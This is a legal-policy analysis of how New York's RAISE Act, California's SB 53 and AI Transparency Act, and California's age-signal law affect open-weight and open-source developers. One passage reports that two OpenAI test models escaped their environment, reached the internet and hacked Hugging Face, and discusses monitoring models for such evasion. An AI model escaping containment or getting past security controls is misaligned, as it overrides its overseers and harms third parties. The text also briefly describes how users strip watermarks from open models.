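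Each statute leaves a developer's duties under other laws in place, so someone hurt by a published model could still sue its developer for negligence. New York's act preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person was responsible for the harm. This can help if a stranger misused the weights, but it is weaker than the protection in Texas's TRAIGA.

### How New York's act changed

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 would have restricted open releases more than the amended version does. It barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have done. It also covered some distilled models, which are trained on the outputs of larger models. The governor signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for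 Frontier AI Models* (2026). That version has neither the ban nor a separate rule for distilled models, so a distilled model now seems to be covered only if its own training exceeds 10²⁶ operations.

Dropping distillation matters for open weights because distillation is a common way to make a model small enough for people to run themselves. Under the first version, a company that kept its largest model private and published a smaller one distilled from it could still have had frontier duties for the smaller one.

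The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum for a first violation fell from 2% of that revenue to 0.2%. The fine alone would rarely decide whether such a company published a model.

The first version of the RAISE Act defined a large developer by its spending on computing, while the amended act uses revenue, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. The change helps some open-weight developers and hurts others. A startup that had spent $150 million training frontier models but earned $50 million a year was a large developer under the first version, but owes only the lighter duties under the amended act. A company with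 $600 million in revenue that trained its only frontier model for $60 million is a large developer now. The first version didn't cover it, because that version's definition of a frontier model included a $100 million cost test, as MultiState notes. As computing gets cheaper, more high-revenue companies will train frontier models for less than $100 million.

New York also dropped an audit requirement during negotiations. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes this to heavy industry influence. Illinois adopted a similar requirement, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it into law on 6 July 2026 despite fierce lobbying by much of the technology industry.

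Perault and Ramaswamy objected that, under the first version, a downstream company could bring a distant developer within the act by using the developer's model in New York. That objection still applies after the amendment because the scope clause is the same. But such a developer now risks a smaller penalty, and the act no longer requires the release itself to be reasonable.

### New York's preparations and OpenAI's request to California

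DIGIT, the office in the Department of Financial Services that will administer New York's act, opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026. Large developers must register by 1 January 2027. On 17 November Attorney General Letitia James announced a new unit to pursue violations of the act and of other AI safety laws, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The unit was still hiring staff. Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit as states crack down* (2026) presented the unit as part of a wider move by states against AI risks.

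DIGIT can also make rules, and these could matter more to open-weight developers than registration. Governor Kathy Hochul has suggested that the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, September 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). A broad kill-switch requirement would revive the argument over SB 1047's shutdown clause.

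DIGIT probably could not impose a kill switch on its own. The act lets it make rules to implement the existing provisions, and to consider further reporting or publication requirements. None of those provisions deals with shutting a model down, so the legislature would probably have to pass a new law.

Part of the pressure to strengthen California's SB 53 has come from OpenAI, which once opposed the law. In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face. The incident did not trigger SB 53's disclosure rules, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). The statute's definitions help explain why. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a catastrophic risk has to cause actual harm on a very large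 scale.

OpenAI responded in August by asking California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity duties throughout development to prevent models from getting around a company's internal controls.

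These changes would apply while the developer still had the only copies of the model, so they would burden open-weight and closed developers about equally. They would also suit open weights better than the current incident rules, because a developer can monitor a model during training but not after publishing it. They might indirectly affect a release if monitoring revealed behaviour that the developer had to report before deciding whether to publish.

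### How outsiders can check compliance

Outsiders cannot easily tell which open-weight developers SB 53 covers, because the law creates no public list of them. They have to look for a framework on a company's website and work out whether the company has trained a model above 10²⁶ operations, though developers need not publish how many operations they used. A company without a framework may be breaking the law, or its models may fall below the threshold.

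The existence of a framework is also ambiguous. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers were already publishing such documents voluntarily. The risk framework by Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, for example, would satisfy SB 53 only if it covered the required topics for Z.AI's own frontier models and Z.AI complied with it.

Incident reports are confidential. California exempts them from its public-records law and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. New York's first annual report is due from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. An attempt to collect a penalty would be easier to see, because the attorney general would have to file a civil suit.

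New York and Illinois must both publish the names of large developers that have filed disclosure statements, which will provide better evidence of which companies accept that the laws apply to them. The lists will show whether any Chinese developers of open weights have filed. A company may also be absent because it has no model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and therefore has nothing to file.

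## California's AI Transparency Act and open licences

The frontier laws don't cover most open models because few developers train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. California's AI Transparency Act has no size threshold and requires AI-generated images, video and audio to carry a hidden mark of their origin. Since 30 September 2026, it has covered anyone who produces a generative system that the public can access in California, including a hobbyist who modifies an open image model and shares the result.

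The act is poorly suited to open-weight models because people who run a model themselves can switch off the marking it requires. The original version required developers to revoke the licence of any user they knew had done this, which standard open licences do not allow. Legislators replaced that rule in August 2026 after a public dispute, but a separate duty on hosting platforms begins on 1 January 2027.

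### Three bills in three years

State senator Josh Becker's SB 942 created the *California AI Transparency Act* in 2024. The act applied only to providers whose systems had more than a million monthly visitors or users. These providers had to offer a free tool for detecting their systems' content, let users add a visible label, and put a hidden mark, called a latent disclosure, in the images, video and audio their systems generated. Their contracts also had to require licensees to keep the marking function.

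The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) delayed the act's start from 1 January to 2 August 2026 and imposed duties on three more groups. From 2027, large online platforms such as social networks must detect the marks and show them to users, and hosting platforms must not knowingly offer systems that do not add them. Makers of cameras, phones and other recording devices have duties from 2028.

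SB 1000, also by Becker, rewrote the act about eight weeks after it took effect. The bill dropped the visible label, deleted the user threshold and changed the licensing rule. The Assembly passed it by 72 votes to 0, and CalMatters' legislative record lists no organisation as opposed. The open-source companies that objected to the licensing rule had asked legislators to amend the rule, not to defeat the bill.

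### How hidden marks work and how users remove them

A latent disclosure is a mark that software can read but people looking at the image do not see. Under the enacted text, the mark must give, either directly or through a link to a permanent web page, the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. It must also follow widely recognised industry standards and be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". Text needs no mark, so the act places few requirements on language models that produce only text.

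One of the two main ways providers can mark a file is to attach metadata, a record that travels with the image or sound. WITNESS (2026), an organisation that helps people capture and verify audiovisual evidence, calls Content Credentials the dominant technology of this kind. A cryptographic signature ties each record to the exact bytes of one file, so even cropping a picture breaks the link. WITNESS asked legislators to require a new mark, linked to the old one, whenever a provider's system makes such an edit, but the enacted text does not include this requirement.

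The other method is a watermark, a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels or sound. According to an Assembly committee analysis in the CalMatters record, screenshots, file compression and ordinary editing programs can strip a watermark. People can also forge one by passing a real photograph through an AI system that returns it unchanged except for the mark.

A company that hosts a model adds the mark on its own servers, so users receive only marked files. They can try to remove the mark, but they have to do it for each file. Someone who holds the weights controls the whole process. If the marking is a separate step in the software, the user can delete that step, which would take an afternoon according to The Build, an engineering blog. If the developer has trained the model to produce a watermark, the user can fine-tune the model to remove that behavior. After either change, every image the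 model makes is unmarked.

As of August 2026, the act did not ban distributing tools that remove marks, as ComplexDiscovery's *California's AI Transparency Act Arrives Alongside Europe's Article 50* points out. AB 3211, which would have banned this, died in the legislature in August 2024, and SB 1000 did not revive the proposal. Someone can therefore publish instructions for switching off a model's watermark without violating the act, although publishing the altered model is riskier.

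*California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists "prohibiting the deletion of a digital watermark" among the new protections. This seems to describe a companion bill, AB 2713. That bill's ban on removing marks applies only to large online platforms, according to the text carried by CalMatters (2026), so it does not cover a person who removes the marking step from a model on a home computer.

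### What "technically feasible" could mean for open weights

Under SB 942, the mark had to carry the required information only where this was "technically feasible and reasonable", and had to be hard to remove only where technically feasible. SB 1000 replaced these two limits with a single one on the whole marking duty, "to the extent it is technically feasible", and dropped the word "reasonable". A developer may therefore have to use a marking method that works but is expensive.

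Users control an open model, so no mark in it can be extraordinarily difficult to remove. The Build concludes that either the feasibility limit cancels the marking duty for open weights entirely, or publishing them in California is illegal. A court could find publication illegal by reasoning that the developer could have complied by keeping the model on its own servers.

Under a more moderate reading, developers must do as much as the technology allows. A developer would have to publish its image model with marking switched on by default, using the most durable method available, but would not break the act if a stranger removed the marking.

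The rest of the act supports this moderate reading. It has a procedure for licensees whose changes make a system noncompliant, which would be pointless if each such change already put the developer in breach. It also regulates sites that offer weights for download, which would be odd if nobody could lawfully publish weights for an image generator. But according to a Senate analysis in the CalMatters record, the bill removed the user threshold so that its duties would also apply to "those who download and modify open-source systems". Legislators evidently did not think the feasibility limit exempted open models altogether.

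Even the moderate reading leaves developers unsure how much to do. If researchers find a watermark that survives most fine-tuning, using it becomes technically feasible, and a model published earlier without it might no longer comply. The developer could update its own download page, but not the copies already in use.

### Who the act covers without a user threshold

The Build estimates that the million-user threshold limited the act to perhaps a dozen companies. The threshold was also hard to apply to open weights, because a developer can count downloads from its own page but not the model's monthly users.

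SB 1000 removed that uncertainty by covering everyone who produces a publicly accessible generative system. A student who fine-tunes an open image model and uploads the result to a public site owes the same basic duties as Google, because people in California can download it. A licence excluding California would not exempt the student.

Becker justified the change by arguing that marking technology costs little compared with developing a model. That comparison is fair for a company that trains a large model from scratch, but weaker for the student, whose fine-tuning might cost less than the time needed to understand the act.

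The student must make sure the model marks its output, as far as technically feasible. The student must also provide a free disclosure verification tool that lets people check whether an image came from the model, and must collect and act on feedback about the tool. SB 1000 made this much easier by allowing small developers to direct users to someone else's tool. The Build considers this option the most important part of the bill for small developers. But the tool must be "clearly and conspicuously accessible" through the system's user interface, and a file of weights has no interface. A link on the download page is the obvious substitute, though it is unclear from the act whether that is enough.

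A less noticed clause in the act could restrict gated downloads. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a provider may not require users to give personal information to access its generative system, beyond what is strictly necessary to comply with the act. Read literally, the clause would stop a developer from requiring users to go through a Hugging Face gate, or fill in a form like Meta's for SAM 3, before downloading a new image generator.

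A court might read the clause more narrowly, since a broad reading would also seem to forbid ordinary customer accounts. If the clause does apply to gates, California has made it harder for developers to find out who and where their users are. A developer trying to keep a model out of the state could still check IP addresses but could not safely ask for a home address.

Systems designed mainly as assistive technology, such as a synthetic voice for someone who cannot speak, are exempt until 2029. A provider that falsely claims this status faces a penalty of $50,000 per violation, ten times the usual amount, and each day counts as a separate violation.

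### What a violation costs

If the model lacked its mark for 30 days, the student would owe 30 × $5,000 = $150,000 at the ordinary rate of $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately. If a court treated the missing mark and a missing verification tool as separate violations, the penalty would be $300,000.

The act does not cap the total penalty or reduce it for smaller violators. After 200 days, the student would owe $1 million for a single failure. That is also the maximum for a first violation under the three frontier laws, which impose that penalty only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

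The state attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels can sue under the act, but private citizens cannot. A provider that loses also pays the plaintiff's legal costs. The Assembly's fiscal analysis predicted only "potential minor costs" to the state justice department for enforcement, which suggests that legislators expected few cases. The prospect of few cases may reassure a hobbyist, but a company deciding whether to publish a model will also consider how large the penalty could become.

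### How the licensing rule changed

To keep content marked, SB 942 required providers above the million-user threshold to revoke a licence within 96 hours if they knew the licensee had removed a system's ability to mark content. This rule applied from 2 August until SB 1000 replaced it on 30 September.

A March 2026 draft of SB 1000 made the rule stricter by cutting the deadline to 48 hours. The June draft set the deadline at 72 hours but applied the rule only to "identifiable" licensees and stated that providers did not have to monitor them (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1000 (Becker)*, 2026). On 21 August, ten days before the end of the session, legislators gave developers an alternative to termination.

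| | SB 942 (2024) | June 2026 draft of SB 1000 | Enacted SB 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must do when licensing | Require the licensee by contract to keep the marking function | Include licence terms requiring compliance and allowing termination | Notify the licensee of its duties under the act |
| When the developer must act | It knows a licensee has removed the marking function | It knows an identifiable licensee's changes have made the system non-compliant | Same as June |
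| What the developer must do then | Revoke the licence within 96 hours | Terminate permission within 72 hours | Terminate permission or send a notice, within 72 hours |
| What the licensee must do | Stop using the system once the licence is revoked | Stop using or offering the system, including copies, after termination | Within 96 hours of a notice, fix the system or stop using and offering it, and report which |
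| If the licensee does not comply | State or local lawyers can seek a court order | Same intention, but with a faulty cross-reference | The developer reports the licensee to the attorney general |
| Duty to monitor licensees | Not mentioned | None | None |

Suppose a developer publishes an image model under Apache 2.0 and discovers at 9 a.m. on a Monday that a particular company has put the model in an app and removed the marking. The developer has until 9 a.m. on Thursday to terminate the company's permission or send it a notice. If the developer sends the notice at 9 a.m. on Thursday, the company has until 9 a.m. the following Monday to restore the marking or withdraw the model, and to tell the developer which it did. If the company does neither or fails to reply, the developer must report it to the attorney general, though the act sets no deadline for that report.

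The enacted rule requires much less of a developer who publishes openly. The developer can explain licensees' duties in a paragraph on the download page and leave the text of Apache 2.0 unchanged. It has no duty to look for violations and cannot send notices to people it can't identify. Since it only has to act on violations it knows about, it also has little reason to investigate rumours.

The Build went further in August, arguing that someone who publishes under a permissive licence has no licensees "in the relevant sense" and so has almost no duties. This is doubtful, because MIT and Apache 2.0 are licences and the people who use a model under them are licensees. Most of them are anonymous, which excuses the developer from acting against them, but a company with a well-known product is easy to identify.

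A licensee that ignores a notice is itself violating the act. SB 1000 deleted the provision that let government lawyers seek a court order against such licensees, but the $5,000 penalty applies to any "violator" of the act. The rule that counts each day of a violation separately does not mention licensees, but it would still apply to a licensee that makes its altered system available to the public, because that licensee has itself become a provider.

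### The dispute over irrevocable licences

In June 2026 GitHub, which Microsoft owns, announced that it had joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the AI company Black Forest Labs in asking for changes to the licensing rule. The four companies said they supported the act's aims but objected that requiring the original developer to revoke licences would make downstream users less certain of their rights. They said open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable so that people can build on others' work without fear of losing permission later.

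The coalition also argued that revocation was unnecessary because the act already applied directly to developers who modify and deploy AI systems. This argument was much stronger under SB 1000 than under SB 942. Under the old threshold, a company with 50,000 users that stripped the marks from a model was not a covered provider, so the state could not act against it until the original developer had revoked the company's licence. Once SB 1000 removed the threshold, the state could pursue the company directly.

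The coalition instead recommended the approach in the EU's code of practice on marking AI content, under which it is enough to tell downstream users about good practice in documentation. According to the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the experts who led the drafting of the code's marking rules considered those rules aligned with California's act. Their statement concerned marking and detection but did not mention licences.

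The strongest reply came from the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that promotes free and open-source software and might have been expected to side with the coalition. In *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, the Conservancy's Bradley Kühn (2026) accused the companies of using open source as cover for opposing a law that would make them treat users better. He made three main arguments about the June draft.

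Kühn accepted that the MIT licence is irrevocable, but pointed out that, like other permissive licences, it lets people who redistribute software add their own conditions. A company could therefore release a model under MIT with an added term that meets California's requirements.

A company can write a licence that restricts how people modify its system, but the licence would no longer be open source in the usual sense. A critic replying to a post by the Software Freedom Conservancy (2026) objected that the June draft required such a restriction, which the accepted definitions of free and open-source software do not permit. An added term also could not help with models that developers had already released under plain MIT or Apache 2.0. The critic noted that those licences allow people to change the code, so a user who removes the marking has not broken the licence and the developer has no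 ground for ending it. A developer that ended it anyway would be in breach.

**The GPL already provides for conflicts with other laws.** The GNU General Public License (GPL) is the best-known copyleft licence, a type that requires anyone who distributes a modified version to use the same terms. Its third version states that if someone cannot satisfy both the licence and another legal obligation, "you may not convey it at all". Kühn added that GPL rights end automatically when someone breaks the licence, so termination is not new to open source. The Software Freedom Conservancy made the point about conflicting obligations in a template letter for supporters to send to their senators.

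The GPL therefore resolves the conflict only by requiring people to stop distributing the software, which would not reassure someone worried that California's rule would discourage open releases. The comparison with automatic termination is also loose, since removing a watermark does not in itself breach the GPL.

Kühn wrote that the widely used AI systems are proprietary services. Kühn also pointed out that GitHub gave no example of a system whose release the act had prevented or would prevent, and argued that this was because there isn't one.

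GitHub's case rested on a prediction, and the lack of an example weakens it. But Kühn's conclusion is too strong, because the licensing rule applied to any licensed system, whether or not it met his standard for free software. Most of the popular models that Chae and colleagues examined have permissive licences, and the conflict would have affected any of those that generate images, video or audio once SB 1000 removed the user threshold.

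WITNESS sided with Kühn in a letter of 17 August. It argued that once a licensee strips the marks, terminating the licence is "the only tool available" to stop it. If some systems mark their images and others do not, people may learn that the marks are unreliable and ignore them.

WITNESS overlooked the state's power to pursue a licensee that offers an unmarked system to the public. Its argument is stronger for licensees who keep the altered system to themselves. For example, the act's main duties do not apply to a political consultancy that runs an unmarked image model on its own computers and posts only the pictures, because it has not made the system publicly accessible. The licensing rule still applies, but only if the developer finds out about the alteration.

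Four days after that letter, the legislature gave developers the choice of sending a notice. According to the committee's summary, the new version accounts for "common digital licensing practices". The summary does not mention the coalition, but the change met the coalition's main objection. Slater cites recent California debates as cases in which open-source developers secured changes without defeating a law's purpose, and this amendment fits that description.

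The enacted rule largely resolves the conflict with irrevocable licences. In an irrevocable licence, the copyright holder promises not to withdraw permission, but the user must still obey other laws. A developer can therefore send a notice without breaking its promise, because the user's duty to stop comes from the state. The developer may still dislike having to report its users to the attorney general, and the rule has no exception for users outside California.

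### What hosting platforms must do from 2027

Under a rule added by AB 853, from 1 January 2027 hosting platforms must not "knowingly make available" a generative system that does not place the disclosures the AI Transparency Act requires. SB 1000 leaves the rule unchanged, and AB 2713 changes only the duties of large online platforms, so the rule will take effect on schedule.

SB 1000 did not amend the rule but made it much broader because, as The Build explains, the rule depends on which systems need marks. Under the old threshold, a platform had to consider models from perhaps a dozen companies. It now has to consider image, video and audio models from anyone in the world, including the student's botanical print model. The rule also has no minimum size for platforms, so a university that mirrors model files has the same duty as Hugging Face.

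Platforms will find it hard to tell which models comply. The software that runs a model, not the weights, adds metadata to an image, so the same weights may produce marked images in one program and unmarked images in another. A platform could check whether the developer's sample code adds a mark, or ask the developer to confirm it, but the act does not specify a test.

The word "knowingly" protects platforms that have not examined a model, but it does not clearly protect one that has received a complaint. If a researcher sends a platform evidence that a video generator does not mark its output, the platform probably has to remove the model or decide that the evidence is wrong. The rule includes no notice period like the one for licensees.

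Penalties are harder to calculate for hosting platforms than for developers. The $5,000 penalty applies to hosting platforms, but the clause that counts each day separately covers covered providers, large online platforms and makers of recording devices, not hosting platforms. Leaving one unmarked model up for 30 days might therefore cost a hosting platform $5,000, while the model's developer would owe $150,000. However, a file-sharing site with more than two million monthly users can also count as a large online platform, so the daily rule might apply to it. If each model were a separate violation, knowingly hosting 1,000 unmarked models would cost at least $5 million.

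The Build predicts that platforms will filter uploads, block users by location, or accept weights only from developers who attest that their models comply, rather than have lawyers assess each model. Any of these measures would affect releases even if the developer was willing to take the legal risk. An attestation rule, for example, could keep a hobbyist's model off the main sites everywhere because the hobbyist was unsure what California required.

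Blocking Californians might work better for a platform than for a developer. The act defines a hosting platform as a site that makes weights available for download "by a resident of the state". The sentence is missing a word or two but most likely refers to downloads by Californians. A platform that blocked Californians from downloading unmarked models could argue that the rule did not apply to those models, and it would not be responsible for copies that people shared elsewhere. Hugging Face's EU block already works similarly.

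GitHub and Hugging Face run hosting platforms, so they have a direct interest in this rule. In its June announcement, GitHub discussed only the licensing provisions and did not say how it will handle unmarked models starting in January.

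## The operating system that excluded California

In February 2026 the volunteers behind MidnightBSD, a free operating system for desktop computers, changed its licence to exclude people in California in response to AB 1043, a state law on children's ages. The law has nothing to do with AI, but an operating system that anyone can download and copy is about as hard to keep out of one state as a file of model weights. MidnightBSD also named the law as its reason, which Tencent never did for its exclusions.

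### What AB 1043 requires

An operating system, such as Windows or Apple's iOS, is the basic software that runs a computer or phone. AB 1043, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, requires operating systems to tell apps roughly how old their users are.

*AB 1043* (GovBuddy, 2025) gives operating-system providers two main duties from 1 January 2027. When someone sets up an account, the system must ask for the age or birth date of the device's main user. When an app later requests this information, the system must report which of four age brackets the user is in: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. The law does not require proof of the age a parent enters. For devices set up before 2027, providers have until July 2027 to add the question.

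Slater points out that these duties suit iOS and Windows because each has one identifiable provider that maintains it centrally. Linux, the best-known open-source operating system, comes in many versions called distributions, and nonprofits or volunteers run a lot of them. A distribution may have no central user accounts, only accounts on each person's machine. A volunteer project can't make people install an update that adds the age question, and anyone who controls the machine can remove the question.

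AB 1043 also left unclear who counted as the provider of such a system. It covered anyone who "develops, licenses, or controls" the software, which Slater thinks could include people who had only contributed code. The law has no clause stating its geographic reach. The closest provision is its definition of an account holder, which refers to the parent of a child "in the state".

Only the attorney general can sue. The penalty is up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $7,500 for an intentional one. A provider that makes a good-faith effort to comply is not liable for sending a wrong age, but this exception doesn't protect a project that sends none. The blogger sk warned in *MidnightBSD Excludes California from Desktop Use Due to Digital Age Assurance Act* that a small project could quickly face millions of dollars in fines. Even at the higher rate, it would take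 134 affected children, each counted once, to pass $1 million. MidnightBSD may not have that many young users in California, but a few penalties could still ruin volunteers with no company behind them.

### How MidnightBSD's licence changed

Lucas Holt started MidnightBSD in 2006 from the code of FreeBSD, an older open-source system. The project announced the exclusion on 27 February 2026 as a temporary measure until it had a better plan. nixCraft, a technology account on Mastodon, copied the notice from the download page. The notice said that from 1 January 2027 California residents were "not authorized to use MidnightBSD for desktop use in the state of California". It explained that the law made no exception for small open-source projects and that MidnightBSD had neither the time nor a plan to comply.

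The project soon replaced this with a broader rule that covered residents of any place that requires operating systems to verify age and was no longer limited to desktop use. It's FOSS's *MidnightBSD Bans Users in Brazil and California, Warns More Regions Could Follow* reproduces the new rule from the licence file.

| Date in 2026 | What MidnightBSD did |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Excluded California residents from desktop use, starting in 2027 |
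| March | Excluded residents of every place with such a law: Brazil from 17 March 2026, California from 1 January 2027, and Colorado, Illinois and New York if their bills passed |
| 31 March | Released version 4.0.4, which includes tools for complying with California's law |

MidnightBSD had started building those tools by 9 March, ten days after it announced it had no time to comply. According to MidnightBSD's *Releases*, version 4.0.4 asks for an age when someone creates an account, and a background program reports the user's age bracket to apps. People in places without such a law can turn the program off with one command, and so can anyone in California who controls their own machine.

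Ageless Linux, which publishes instructions for removing age-reporting software, found that the tools included a function for app developers that misread most of the answers it received. But the operating system's developers shipped the tools within five weeks, which suggests that AB 1043's technical demands were lighter than they had first thought.

Brazil's law was harder to satisfy because it does not accept an age that users declare themselves. The developer who added the tools acknowledged that they would not satisfy that law or a bill proposed in New York, because both required ID checks. Holt explained in MidnightBSD's *Age Verification* (2026) that the project had the resources to comply with only some of the laws and had banned users in the other places. It had written a ban for California but was also working to comply with that state's law.

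*MidnightBSD 4.0.4* (The Distrowrite Project, 2026) reports that the exclusion still stood in April 2026, after the tools had shipped. MidnightBSD does not appear to have announced a change since. If the March wording remains, the ban on Californians will begin on 1 January 2027, although California has since exempted most open-source systems from the law that prompted the ban.

Like Tencent's licence term, the exclusion does not stop anyone from downloading the software. One person who replied to nixCraft noted that the download page showed a warning but did not seem to block visitors.

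### What other projects did

A few other projects chose to exclude users. Linux Magazine's *Some Linux Distros Skirt Age Verification Laws* reports that distributions made by Adenix forbid use by residents of any state that follows California's example. The makers of DB48X, open-source software that runs a pocket calculator, announced that they would ban Californians from 2027, according to the mailing-list post *Fines issued, but nobody outside of the UK has paid yet*. AB 1043 defined an operating system so broadly that it could cover a calculator's software.

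Larger projects looked for ways to comply. The leader of Fedora, a widely used Linux distribution, considered storing the user's age in a file on their machine, where apps could read it without sending it anywhere. A developer of Ubuntu, another popular distribution, proposed an optional way for apps to ask for an age bracket. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, had no concrete plans, according to Mysterium VPN, which sells software for hiding a user's location. When Ageless Linux reviewed MidnightBSD's tools, no Linux distribution had shipped a complete system, so MidnightBSD was among the first projects to build what California wanted.

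Other developers said they would not comply, including those of Artix and Devuan, according to Clippy's *OSes Against Age Verification*. In hpb42's discussion thread *Revise age verification terms for MidnightBSD*, one reader couldn't see why such small projects were bothering to respond.

### How California and Colorado responded

California Assembly member Buffy Wicks, who wrote AB 1043, introduced a bill to amend it, AB 1856, on 11 February 2026. The new bill began as a response to Newsom, who had asked legislators when he signed AB 1043 to fix problems that streaming services and game developers had raised about accounts that families share. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856* (2026), an analysis from April, gives this reason for the bill, and the version it analyses has no exemption for open-source software. CyberInsider instead attributes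 the bill to concerns from Linux developers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Those concerns may explain the bill's final form.

The April version did exempt operating systems without an account-setup feature from the duties. Legislators added the open-source exemption in May, according to Linuxiac's *California's Age Verification Bill Passes with Linux Exemption Intact*. Both chambers passed the bill in late August without a vote against it, and GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026) records that the governor signed it on 10 September. The exemption therefore became law before the duties began.

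Under the enacted text, someone who distributes an operating system under "license terms that permit a recipient to copy, redistribute, and modify the software" is not an operating-system provider. Slater credits open-source developers and community members with explaining the problem to legislators. MidnightBSD had urged its users to write to their representatives, but there is no evidence that its own exclusion of California changed the law.

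EFF calls the exemption a win for open-source developers but finds it unclear how the law applies when a company builds an open-source system into a commercial product. The exemption mentions applications, but it is part of the definition of an operating-system provider, so developers of open-source apps may still have to request users' ages.

App stores have no open-source exemption either. The law defines them broadly enough that a distribution's own download service for other people's programs might count as one. The service would then have to request an age signal from an operating system that no longer has to send one.

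Colorado passed a similar age-signal law, SB 26-051, which takes effect in 2028. *The Quiet Clause That May Save Linux From Age‑Verification Laws* (Hall, 2026) partly credits Carl Richell, chief executive of System76, which sells computers with Linux preinstalled, for the law's open-source exemption. Colorado's exemption requires the same permission to copy, redistribute and modify as California's, but also requires that the provider not impose "technical or contractual restrictions" on installing modified versions. A company that published its phone software under an open licence but prevented users from installing modified versions on its phones would have a better case for exemption in California than in Colorado.

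MidnightBSD's exclusion of Californians could now weaken its claim to the exemption, because the state could argue that the licence does not really give every recipient the required permissions. A ban on Colorado residents would look even more like a contractual restriction on installing the software. Tencent's exclusion created a similar problem under the EU's AI Act. MidnightBSD would probably be safer in California if it removed the ban.

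### How far the comparison with model weights holds

MidnightBSD's developers have no more control over their users than open-weight model developers do. But they differ from many model developers in other ways that affect whether an exemption like AB 1856's would make sense for weights.

MidnightBSD is a volunteer project, with resources closer to those of the student who shares a modified image model than to those of Meta or Tencent. The frontier laws' main penalties apply only to large companies, which can afford to write a safety framework. MidnightBSD's reaction to AB 1043 is therefore weak evidence of how such companies will react to the frontier laws.

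However, California's exemption covers any provider whose licence qualifies, including Canonical, regardless of the provider's resources. If legislators copied this test into an AI law, the law would exempt both the student's model and Tencent's Hy3, which has an Apache 2.0 licence.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1043* (2025) lists cyberbullying, scams and violent pornography among the dangers that children face online. An age signal can reduce these dangers on each device that sends one. If, for example, open-source systems ran 2% of children's computers and phones, exempting them would leave the law in force on the other 98% and preserve most of its benefit. A determined child could install an exempt system to avoid the signal, but lying about their age would be easier.

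The same reasoning does not work for the catastrophic risks that the frontier laws address. A person planning an attack would look for the capable model with the fewest safeguards, so a single exempt model could undo much of the benefit of regulating the others. Hidden marks on AI images are an intermediate case, because most people who make pictures have no reason to avoid the marks, but someone producing a political fake would choose a model without them.

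California could exempt MidnightBSD without weakening the law much, because much larger companies supply the operating systems on most phones and computers. *App Stores Face Age Verification Task in Cleared California Bill* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) named Apple and Alphabet, Google's parent company, as the companies that would bear the duty. Holwerda (2026) reported in *Age verification exemptions for open source operating systems feel like Phyrric victories* that Microsoft announced a Windows feature in September 2026 that lets apps find out a user's age group. App developers must also act if they have clear evidence that a user's age differs from the age signal.

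Other companies could take over some AI duties in a similar way. A business that builds an open image model into an app can add the marks itself, and a social network can check for them when people upload pictures. But if someone runs a model at home to plan a cyberattack, there may be no company between the developer and the user, and the developer's tests and safeguards before release may be the only precautions anyone takes.

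## Whether a state may regulate developers elsewhere

MidnightBSD's volunteers excluded Californians without finding out whether California could have enforced its age law against the project. Developers of open weights also have to judge how far a state could enforce its law against them. The state needs a court with power over the developer, and its law must comply with the federal Constitution and not have been overridden by Congress. These limits protect hobbyists and foreign companies more than large American developers.

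### Which courts have power over a developer

Personal jurisdiction is a court's power over a particular defendant. A state's courts can hear any claim against a company that has its headquarters there, so California can sue Meta in its own courts over any model. They can hear a claim against a developer based elsewhere only if the developer deliberately dealt with the state, the claim arises from or relates to those dealings, and it is fair to make the developer defend itself there.

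The Supreme Court explained the second requirement in *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021). A woman had died in Montana in a Ford Explorer that the company first sold in Washington State and later owners took to Montana. Ford argued that Montana's courts had no power over it because it had not designed, built or sold that car there. The Court ruled against Ford because the company advertised, sold and serviced the same kind of car in Montana.

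Model weights can travel in the same way. Suppose an Ohio company sells hosted access to its model in California and also publishes the weights. Someone downloads them in Oregon, takes them to California and uses them to cause harm there. The company's sales in California probably give the state's courts power over it, even though it never supplied that copy to a Californian. A hobbyist in Ohio with no other dealings in California has a better defence. The *Ford* opinion distinguishes isolated sales from continuous business and leaves open how the rule applies to internet transactions.

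In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other states, held that a company can aim its conduct at a state without singling that state out, provided its contacts there are its own choice and not random or isolated. Brandon Briskin used his phone in California to buy clothes online from a shop that processed payments through Shopify, a Canadian company. He alleged that Shopify had secretly installed tracking files on the phone and collected his data. Shopify argued that it treated Californians like everyone else, but the court let the case proceed.

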